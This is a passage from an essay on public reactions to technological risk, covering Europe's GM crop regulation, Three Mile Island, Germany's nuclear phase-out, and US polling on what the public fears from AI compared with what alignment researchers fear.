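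Distrust left by the beef scandal can't fully explain the backlash either. More than 1.2 million people in Austria signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, before the country had found a single infected cow. Claire Marris and colleagues ran focus groups in five European countries around 2000 and found that people generally thought the beef scandal was typical of how governments and companies behave.

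Europeans had accepted the technology in at least one form. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée made from modified tomatoes. The cans were labelled as such and cheaper than ordinary purée, and they sold well for more than two years. Shoppers could choose the purée knowingly and save money, but they had no such choice or benefit with the soybeans.

### The potatoes nobody sold

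In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television that rats had suffered stunted growth and weakened immunity after eating potatoes with an added snowdrop gene. He thought it very unfair to use the public as guinea pigs. Within days the institute suspended him and stopped him from talking to the press.

The experiment could not support what he said. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed it in 1999 and found flaws in its design and analysis, including too few rats and poorly matched diets. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published part of the work that October alongside a critique. The potatoes were experimental and no shop had sold them, so even a sound result would have applied to that potato, not to soybeans.

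When 22 scientists publicly backed Pusztai in February 1999, newspapers ran a wave of alarmed stories about "Frankenstein food". As at Love Canal, people who questioned the alarm looked complicit in a cover-up, partly because the institute had silenced Pusztai. British supermarkets rushed to remove genetically modified ingredients from their products.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals of modified crops until the EU had rules to label and trace them. The EU had approved none since the previous autumn and approved no more until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay but did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

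The EU adopted the rules the five governments wanted. Directive 2001/18, adopted in March 2001, required an assessment of each crop's risks to health and the environment, monitoring after the crop went on sale, and a new approval after at most ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added requirements for labels and for records tracking crops from farm to shop.

Opposition continued anyway. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant corn, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so in all or part of their territory. Modified crops reach European consumers mainly through livestock, which eat large amounts of imported modified soy. The labeling law is meant to give consumers a choice, but it doesn't cover meat and milk from these animals.

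### What the courts did

Judges repeatedly ruled that European authorities had to follow their own law on modified crops. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had broken the law by failing to act on a 2001 application to approve a modified corn. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Italy, which had prosecuted farmers for planting a modified corn, couldn't use emergency powers to ban it without evidence of a serious risk.

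The ruling with the largest consequences came in July 2018 and concerned gene editing, which can change DNA at a chosen spot without adding anything from another species. The 2001 directive exempted older methods, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. The court decided that the exemption didn't cover methods developed mostly since 2001. A plant with a single deliberate mutation therefore had to go through the full procedure for genetically modified organisms, even though one with thousands of random mutations could be sold like any other plant.

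The court was interpreting a text from 2001, and its reading was defensible because the newer methods lacked the long safety record that the exemption relied on. But the result made little sense as a way to manage risk, and changing it required new legislation.

### The safety reviews and the objections they can't answer

The two most influential scientific reviews came out in 2010 and 2016. In the first, the European Commission summed up more than 130 research projects that the EU had funded over 25 years, and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In the second, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined some 900 studies and also compared the health of Americans and Canadians, who had been eating genetically modified food since the mid-1990s, with that of western Europeans, who mostly hadn't.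 The Academies found no differences in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or several other conditions that they could attribute to the food.

A comparison of whole countries could miss a small effect, and a good record for existing crops doesn't show that every future crop will be safe. But 20 years of people eating these crops is a far better test than anyone had for recombinant bacteria in 1975. The 2016 review also found one serious problem: weeds in many places had become resistant to the weedkillers that farmers spray on modified crops. That is a problem for farming and perhaps for wildlife, but shoppers in 1999 were mostly worried about whether the food was safe to eat.

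Many objections had nothing to do with toxicity, so feeding studies couldn't settle them. The people in Marris's focus groups wanted to know who needed these crops, who would profit, and why nobody had asked them. They didn't demand zero risk. Others objected to patents that let a few companies control seed, or worried that pollen would spoil organic harvests. Someone may reasonably refuse a safe product because of who sells it, just as people boycott goods over working conditions.

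Safety was nonetheless the argument with legal force, at least until 2015. A government that disliked Monsanto's patents had to claim a danger to health or the environment to keep the seed out. This gave critics a reason to exaggerate the danger and defenders an excuse to treat every critic as ignorant of science.

### Europe changes its mind about some plants

In 2021 the Commission concluded that the old rules no longer suited gene-edited plants, and in 2023 it proposed new ones. The European Parliament and the member governments completed the law on June 17, 2026. It came into force on July 16, and most of it applies from July 17, 2028, according to J A Kemp (2026), a firm of patent attorneys.

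The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sorts these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have occurred in nature or come from conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size of most kinds of genetic change and on the number of changes in each protein-coding gene and in the whole plant. Once the authorities have confirmed that it does, the rules on genetically modified organisms no longer apply to it. Category 2 plants are more heavily edited and still need a risk assessment, an approval and a label.

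Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1. This rule responds to harms that did occur in the fields, but it isn't very consistent. Conventionally bred weedkiller-tolerant plants face no such restriction, even though, according to the law's preamble, weedkiller-tolerant plants can cause problems whatever method the breeder used.

Opponents have lost the argument over labels. Only the seed of category 1 plants will carry one, so farmers will know the plants are gene-edited but shoppers won't. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) quotes Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group Safe Food Advocacy Europe, who warns of "invisible and undetectable" plants. Lawmakers answer that no laboratory can distinguish a deliberate change from an identical natural one. This is true, but a label can rest on paperwork, as it does for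 free-range eggs, which no laboratory test can verify either.

The same critics fear that patents will strengthen the largest seed companies. The law still allows patents but requires breeders of category 1 plants to disclose them in a public database. The Commission must also publish a study of the effects of patents within a year (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

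### Why one set of rules bent sooner

The scientists who raised the alarm in 1974 wanted to do the experiments themselves. Their warning was more credible because it went against their interests, as is true of some AI researchers who warn about their own field today. They could also withdraw the warning when the evidence improved. Curtiss was known for his caution, so people took his change of mind seriously. In Europe the alarm came mainly from campaigners, newspapers and one dissenting scientist, while the reassurance came from companies and from officials who had lost much of the public's trust. A new safety study couldn't change many minds if people distrusted its funders.

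Self-criticism did have a drawback. Fredrickson describes how fear spread to the public after Asilomar and set off years of angry argument over research that the scientists believed they had just made safe. Many people first heard of recombinant DNA when its inventors announced that it might be dangerous. But the argument ended within about five years, and no scandal like the one over beef had preceded it.

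The form of the rules mattered as much as the trust. The NIH's guidelines included a procedure that let its director change them without asking Congress. The EU's definition of a modified organism was in a directive that only the Parliament and the member governments could amend, after the Commission had proposed a change. Europe also faced less pressure to change its rules. American biologists were desperate to get on with their work, but European shoppers got no obvious benefit from soybeans that made weeding easier.

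The harm that biologists feared in 1974 was plausible, but it never appeared. Their pause was proportionate to what they knew, since it stopped only two kinds of experiment for about seven months, whereas Vellucci's attempt at a total ban was disproportionate. K-12 probably couldn't have caused an epidemic, so it's hard to credit the guidelines with preventing one. But they would have helped if the fear had been right, and they gave biologists time to find out whether it was. They were well suited to preventing accidents, though irrelevant to weapons. The NIH still uses them in a much-amended form.

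Nobody has shown that eating approved modified crops harms people, so Europe's reaction was out of proportion as a judgment about health, though it was reasonable as a demand to know what was in the food. Labels met that demand in principle, but shops mostly stopped selling food that would need one. The approval system did nothing about patents, and may have favored the biggest companies because they could best afford its costs. The system remains in place under Directive 2001/18 for crops that contain genes from unrelated species. According to the preamble to the 2026 law, there is no sign that these requirements need changing, sixteen years after the Commission concluded in its own review that such crops were no riskier in themselves than others.

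## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Unlike genetic engineering, nuclear power did have the accident people feared. On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Very little radiation reached the public, but the operators had badly misunderstood what their reactor was doing. The accident led to good safety reforms. American reactor building had collapsed several years earlier, though people hold the accident responsible for ending it.

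### The stuck valve

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed. The reactor shut itself down, but a core keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed.

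No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators judged it from the water level in a connected tank. That level looked too high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and about half of it melted. The containment building, a thick concrete shell around the reactor, stayed intact.

Official statements over the next few days made matters worse. On Wednesday morning Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor said everything was under control, but by the afternoon he was saying the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, uses an assurance from Thursday, "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site", as a chapter title.

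On Friday a helicopter measured high radiation directly above the plant. NRC officials in Washington mistook this for a reading taken where people lived, and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. On Saturday, reports spread that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. It couldn't have, because there was no free oxygen to burn with it, but the NRC's experts didn't agree on this until Sunday. About 140,000 people left home, and 98% of them were back within three weeks, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*.

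### A dose too small to study

The NRC estimates that the 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of additional radiation. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem. A common rule of thumb is that each rem (1,000 millirem) adds about 0.0005 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, which gives:

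2,000,000 people × 0.001 rem × 0.0005 deaths per rem = 1 death

About 400,000 of those 2 million people would die of cancer anyway.

*Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the nuclear industry's lobby group, NEI, reports that researchers have carried out more than a dozen health studies. Most found no effect from radiation, though some found small rises in lung cancer and leukemia. *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities* points out that the official doses would raise cancer rates by less than 0.05%, too little for any study to detect. Researchers who accepted those doses would have to attribute any larger increase to something else, so the studies can't confirm that the doses were low.

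Some people doubt the official dose estimates. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry indicating nearly 1,000 mSv* accepts that exposure to gamma rays was no more than a year's background radiation, but argues against simply dismissing hundreds of residents' accounts of reddened skin, hair loss, nausea and vomiting. Radiation normally causes such symptoms only at around 1,000 times the highest official estimate. Government agencies took thousands of samples of air, water, milk and soil and found only traces of radioactive material from the plant, so the official estimates are much more likely to be right. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the main health effect was mental distress.

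### What the accident signaled

Slovic's argument that a small accident in a poorly understood system is evidence about the system's risk applies to Three Mile Island, as a rough calculation shows. In 1975 a government study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By March 1979 American power reactors had run for a total of about 500 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2.5%. If the real rate was 1 in 1,000, the chance was about 39%, or 16 times as high.

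Suppose that the day before the accident someone gave the higher rate a 10% chance of being correct and the official rate 90%. The accident should have raised the odds in favor of the higher rate from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. So it was reasonable to become much more worried about meltdowns, even though the accident may have killed nobody. It was also reasonable to become less worried about what happens after a meltdown, since the containment had held, but this got less attention.

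Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why accidents like this one have such large consequences. Slovic was one of the co-authors. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. An event produces information. Scientists, officials, reporters and neighbors pass it on, and each of them drops some parts and stresses others.
2. Alarm grows if there is a great deal of information, if experts disagree in public, if the story is dramatic, or if it calls up a powerful symbol. At Three Mile Island the hydrogen bubble provided the drama, and nuclear power already made people think of mushroom clouds.
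3. People interpret what they hear with mental shortcuts and the help of their friends and political allies. They ask what the event implies about future accidents, and they may come to see a place or an industry as tainted.
4. They respond by protesting, moving away, or demanding new rules.
5. Those responses have effects of their own, which people interpret in turn. The effects spread to other companies, other countries, and sometimes other technologies.

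The response can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. Society can also play down dangers, and Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples.

This account is flexible enough to describe almost any outcome after the fact, and Kasperson and colleagues admitted it was not yet a full theory. A follow-up, *Social amplification of risk*, applied it to 128 hazard events. Media coverage and public perceptions strongly affected the social and economic damage. But the amount of amplification depended on the hazard's characteristics, so the public wasn't reacting at random.

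Kasperson and colleagues also denied that there is any "true" risk that society then distorts. That is hard to accept, since they themselves wrote that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, and the reaction would not have been puzzling otherwise.

### Training, control rooms and a private police force

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. But it didn't put all the blame on the operators, because their training had not prepared them for a slow leak and more than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes.

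The commission also found that a similar incident had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same type of valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo about the danger, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed eight investigations and found that the NRC, the nuclear regulator, had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had thought most of them unimportant.

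The reforms dealt with these failures quite directly. The NRC revised operators' training and improved control room instruments. It put at least two resident inspectors at each plant and required regular emergency drills. The industry set up its own policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other utilities, to inspect each plant, and it gives the results to the plant's top executives. It also circulates reports of mishaps, a practice that might have prevented the 1979 accident.

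Industries often police themselves too gently, but nuclear companies had an unusual reason to be strict, since a second meltdown anywhere in the country could have ruined all of them. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, the industry's own safety organization, then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives left. The NRC's shutdown helped INPO, which might have had much less influence without a government regulator.

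Reactor performance improved a great deal. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. Companies also make more money when their plants run without interruption, so the reforms don't account for all of the improvement. Outsiders can't easily judge how much INPO contributed, because it keeps its plant evaluations confidential.

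No American power reactor has melted down in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, the chance of such a record would be about 1%, so the true risk is very probably lower than that. But we can't tell from this record whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. There has been at least one close call. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor as far as its thin inner lining. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the problem in time.

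### Orders had already stopped

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 through 1978, and they later canceled all 13. The slump began about five years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused it.

Most of this had financial causes. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. High interest rates made projects that took a decade to build especially expensive. Construction costs were also rising quickly. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) studied reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Over that period, construction cost per unit of capacity, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, nearly tripled.

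Cost and public fear are partly linked causes. Opponents of nuclear power had been fighting plants in hearings and courts since the 1960s, and regulators kept adding requirements while plants were under construction. Some of these requirements were needed. A worker with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and the wiring rules that applied before the fire were inadequate.

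The accident added to the nuclear industry's problems. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for months, and changes to half-built plants added to their cost. New rules on emergency planning also gave local governments a way to obstruct a plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation plans for the Shoreham reactor, which cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service. Even so, companies completed dozens of reactors after 1979, and American nuclear output more than doubled in the 1980s. Three Mile Island probably helped prevent a recovery in orders, but orders would have been in a long slump even without it.

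### What replaced Germany's reactors

Public fear had a clearer effect in Germany. The country already had a plan to give up nuclear power, but in 2010 the government extended the lives of its reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested, and within weeks the government had taken eight of the country's 17 reactors offline. It soon decided to close the rest by 2022.

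Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the electricity from Germany's closed nuclear plants. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports, gas and lignite (a particularly dirty coal) replaced most of the rest.

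They then worked out how much pollution the additional burning caused and how much harm that pollution did. Their 2020 draft put the result at more than 1,100 deaths a year in Germany. It valued each death at $7.9 million and arrived at the following costs:

| Effect of the closures | Cost, billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| More expensive electricity production | 1.6 |
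| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower risk from accidents and waste | −0.2 |
| Total | about 12 |

The number of deaths is uncertain. A second method in the same draft, based on air quality monitors near the power plants, gave an estimate of the damage from deaths that was about half as large. When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in 2022, they put the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, well below the draft's estimate. Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022) that the published version used data up to 2019 and allowed for the possibility that the phase-out had sped up investment in renewable energy.

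The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that the draft left out deaths in neighboring countries, although pollution crosses borders. But the draft's estimate of climate damage may be too high, because the EU caps emissions from power plants and more emissions in Germany can mean fewer elsewhere. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a campaign group that favors nuclear power, puts the toll at 24,000 premature deaths, which would be about 1,600 a year, more than in the draft.

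Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* quotes a more basic complaint from the energy researcher Mark Delucchi. He said that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the real question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Jarvis replied that the German debate had been about prices and carbon, with little attention to air pollution. Both have a point. The study makes a strong case against closing reactors while coal plants are still running, but it offers little evidence on whether a country that has already given up coal should keep its reactors.

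When nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley shut down in the 1980s under stricter safety enforcement, coal plants replaced their output, and Edson Severnini (2017) found that babies in the most affected places were born lighter. In Japan, electricity prices rose after the country shut its reactors, people used less heating, and research cited by Jarvis and colleagues found more deaths in very cold weather.

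### The case for closing reactors anyway

Average damage may be the wrong measure if people mainly fear a rare catastrophe. In their draft, Jarvis and colleagues asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. The phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost was about $750 billion. The closures would break even only if Germany faced a one-in-three chance of an accident that bad during those years. An estimate they cite for the world's reactors implies that Germany's chance was at most about 1%.

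At the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, the chance of an accident needed to justify the phase-out falls to about one in ten, which is still far too high. But an accident could be worse than Fukushima, where the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea. If a German accident near a large city cost ten times as much, the required chance would be about 1%. The phase-out can therefore be defended on these grounds only by combining the lowest estimate of its cost with an accident far worse than Fukushima. Past accidents are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, such as the seizure by Russian troops of Europe's largest nuclear plant, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, in 2022.

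Germany has no permanent site for its most radioactive waste and may not choose one before the 2040s. That is a serious failure, but most of the waste existed before 2011, and closing the reactors did not remove it. The argument about weapons is strong in general, because the equipment that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, but it is a weak defense of Germany's phase-out, which left the country's enrichment plant running.

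### Public opinion turns around

In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out of nuclear power. When the country's last three reactors closed in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought it was the wrong decision. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, Gallup found 61% in favor of nuclear energy in 2025, up from 44% in 2016, and by 2026 it was comparing attitudes toward living near nuclear plants and data centers. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024, its owner agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft.

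Reactors are still expensive, however, despite their popularity. Two new ones opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. If fear had been the main obstacle, more American reactors would probably be under construction by now.

### A good repair and a bad substitute

The accident at Three Mile Island did little or no physical harm to the public, but it exposed a real danger. The alarm in the spring of 1979 was reasonable, since officials kept contradicting one another and the industry had been wrong about how well it understood its plants. Germany's reaction to Fukushima in 2011 is harder to defend, because the accident was good evidence about reactors on coasts exposed to tsunamis but much weaker evidence about reactors in Bavaria.

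The American reforms of training, control rooms and inspection fit the problem well because investigators had found out what went wrong before they recommended changes. The German phase-out lowered the risk of a nuclear accident, but it probably caused more deaths than it prevented, because coal plants replaced much of the lost nuclear power and their pollution kills people. Nobody protested about the deaths from coal pollution, which doctors couldn't trace to particular plants.

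INPO and the NRC's resident inspectors are still at work. The phase-out has lasted too, despite the change in public opinion, because a country can't easily reopen reactors it has begun to dismantle.

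## What the public fears from AI, beside what researchers fear

The Germans who marched against nuclear power in 2011 mostly feared a meltdown. People who dislike AI have many different reasons, and only some of these relate to misalignment. In October 2026, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate a list of possible dangers from AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the ratings and also finds that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good.

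| Risk from the growth of AI | Share calling it a high risk | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Misuse, or misalignment if nobody told the AI to do it |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | Social harm |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Social harm, close to the gradual loss of human influence |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Social harm |
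| Human extinction | 33% | Misalignment or misuse, depending on the cause |

None of the five items covers only what alignment researchers fear. Someone worried about hacking may picture a criminal with an AI tool, or an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own. People could also cause extinction deliberately, for instance by using AI to design a virus. The item about decisions is close to one of the researchers' fears, but the researchers worry about whole governments and companies, while many respondents were probably thinking of people who can't write a letter without a chatbot.

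Jobs and inequality are the clearest cases of social harm. Majorities in both parties see a high risk to jobs, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans see a high risk of greater inequality.

Young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones, which is unusual for a scare about technology. In 1954, adults condemned comics that children loved. But 65% of Americans under 30 say AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. Young adults are also heavy users of AI, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their hostility well. They could still be wrong about the dangers, since using a chatbot teaches them little about how a frontier model behaves in a laboratory.

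### People with AI, or AI on its own

In late September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, which is close to a choice between misuse and misalignment. 52% were more concerned about humans, and 33% about autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that humanity would not be harmed, and 12% had no opinion.

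The majority's answer fits the record so far, since scammers and hackers already use AI and no autonomous agent has done harm on a comparable scale. Alignment researchers worry mainly about what more capable agents will do later. Still, 33% is a large share for a danger that most people know from films, and some of the 52% presumably fear both.

The same poll found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them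 to slow down.

Opinion on AI's everyday effects barely changed between March and September. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good. In September the figures were 53% and 34%, a difference well within sampling error. The larger shift came earlier, since only 44% had expected more harm in April 2025. Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news before the September poll, but this question may be a poor way to detect their effect because a rogue agent in a laboratory has little to do with anyone's day-to-day life.

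The public directs much of its suspicion at the people in charge of AI. In a May poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies wanted to give themselves more power. Yet 71% also thought the companies were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances, which is a more balanced view than people usually take of the targets of a moral panic.

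### What "human control" means to a truck driver

Another September poll, by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, seems to show that the public's views are much closer to those of alignment researchers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

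"Human control" can mean several things, so the public's wish for it may not match researchers' fear of losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of people said they wouldn't take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. When asked to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human involved. These people want a person to make or share the decision. They would object even to an AI supervisor that obeyed its owners perfectly, which wouldn't be a loss of control in the sense that concerns alignment researchers.

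The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who had both kinds of worry. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said that people relate to it. If a pollster had asked him about human control of AI, his answer would not have shown which worry was behind it.

Human control of AI has support from both parties, which matters for passing legislation. The parties differ more on speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and the gap could widen if Republican voters come to agree with him. 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

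### Most AI experts aren't alignment researchers

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published a comparison of AI experts and the public based on surveys from 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. The public was also more pessimistic about work, with 64% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. But more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

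Those surveys are old by the standards of AI, and they cover experts in general. The late 2023 survey of AI researchers, which included questions about extinction, also covered how much concern other scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening inequality.

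Ordinary Americans had priorities much like the researchers' in a study by Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research on reasoning and psychology. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes how the organization compiled a list of 16 worries people had expressed about AI online and, in October 2025, asked 403 people to rate each one. The top three were all forms of misuse: misinformation, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, so they may not be typical.

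The public and AI researchers in general have much the same worries about misuse. They differ more over jobs and over whether AI will be good overall. Studying alignment failures is a specialty within AI research, so a poll that groups all AI experts together will understate how worried the specialists are.

### Likely extinction, low priority

People can believe something alarming about AI without it affecting how they vote. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

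The overlap is therefore about 2% of voters (27 minus 25), so about 7% of the people who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be as high as 11%, which is still small. Believing that AI will probably kill everybody seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

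Many of these voters probably didn't mean what they said in the way they would mean that prices are too high. If they did, they would be vastly underreacting, which is the opposite of a moral panic. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Other polls support this. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

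Another, less psychological explanation is that a voter who takes the danger seriously but trusts neither party to deal with it has little reason to vote on it.

AI seemed to matter more to voters in the fall, but mostly because pollsters asked about it differently. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October 8–12 in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote. But people could name several issues, and 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. The 35% is therefore not comparable to the 6% from four months earlier.

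In other surveys before the midterm elections, familiar issues came out on top. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, 73% the future of democracy and 68% health care. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led in Gallup's poll. Data center construction, a local issue and so easier to vote on than extinction, did fairly well there, with 30% rating it extremely important, against 47% for the Iran war.

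Voters in the election survey had to pick one issue. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else.

Salience can rise quickly, and a policy window opens when it does. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court had done it. By the same reasoning, the 27% might become a political force after a serious accident. But they might also want something very different from what they now tell pollsters, since few of them have had any reason to think the issue through.

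### How the question shapes the answer

Polls differ widely on how many people fear extinction from AI. One of the older polls, by YouGov, surveyed 1,000 adult US citizens in April 2023.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
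| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival and also deny that the risk is high. Campaigners will prefer to quote 73%, while people who think the fear is marginal will prefer 27%. The ABC figure is probably the best of the four for judging how many people see extinction as a serious prospect, because calling a risk "high" at least requires a judgment of its size.

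YouGov's survey also shows how readily people can say they are concerned. YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI came fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. A quarter of people were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion. Before YouGov named any causes, 43% said they were concerned about the human race ending, yet 66% later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war should also fear extinction. Naming a cause gave people something to picture, and their concern rose.

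Changing a poll's wording doesn't always affect the answers much. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the warning from technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% with both that warning and the critics' reply. An earlier YouGov poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about concern over extinction. The April survey moved that phrase to later in the questionnaire, and concern was the same.

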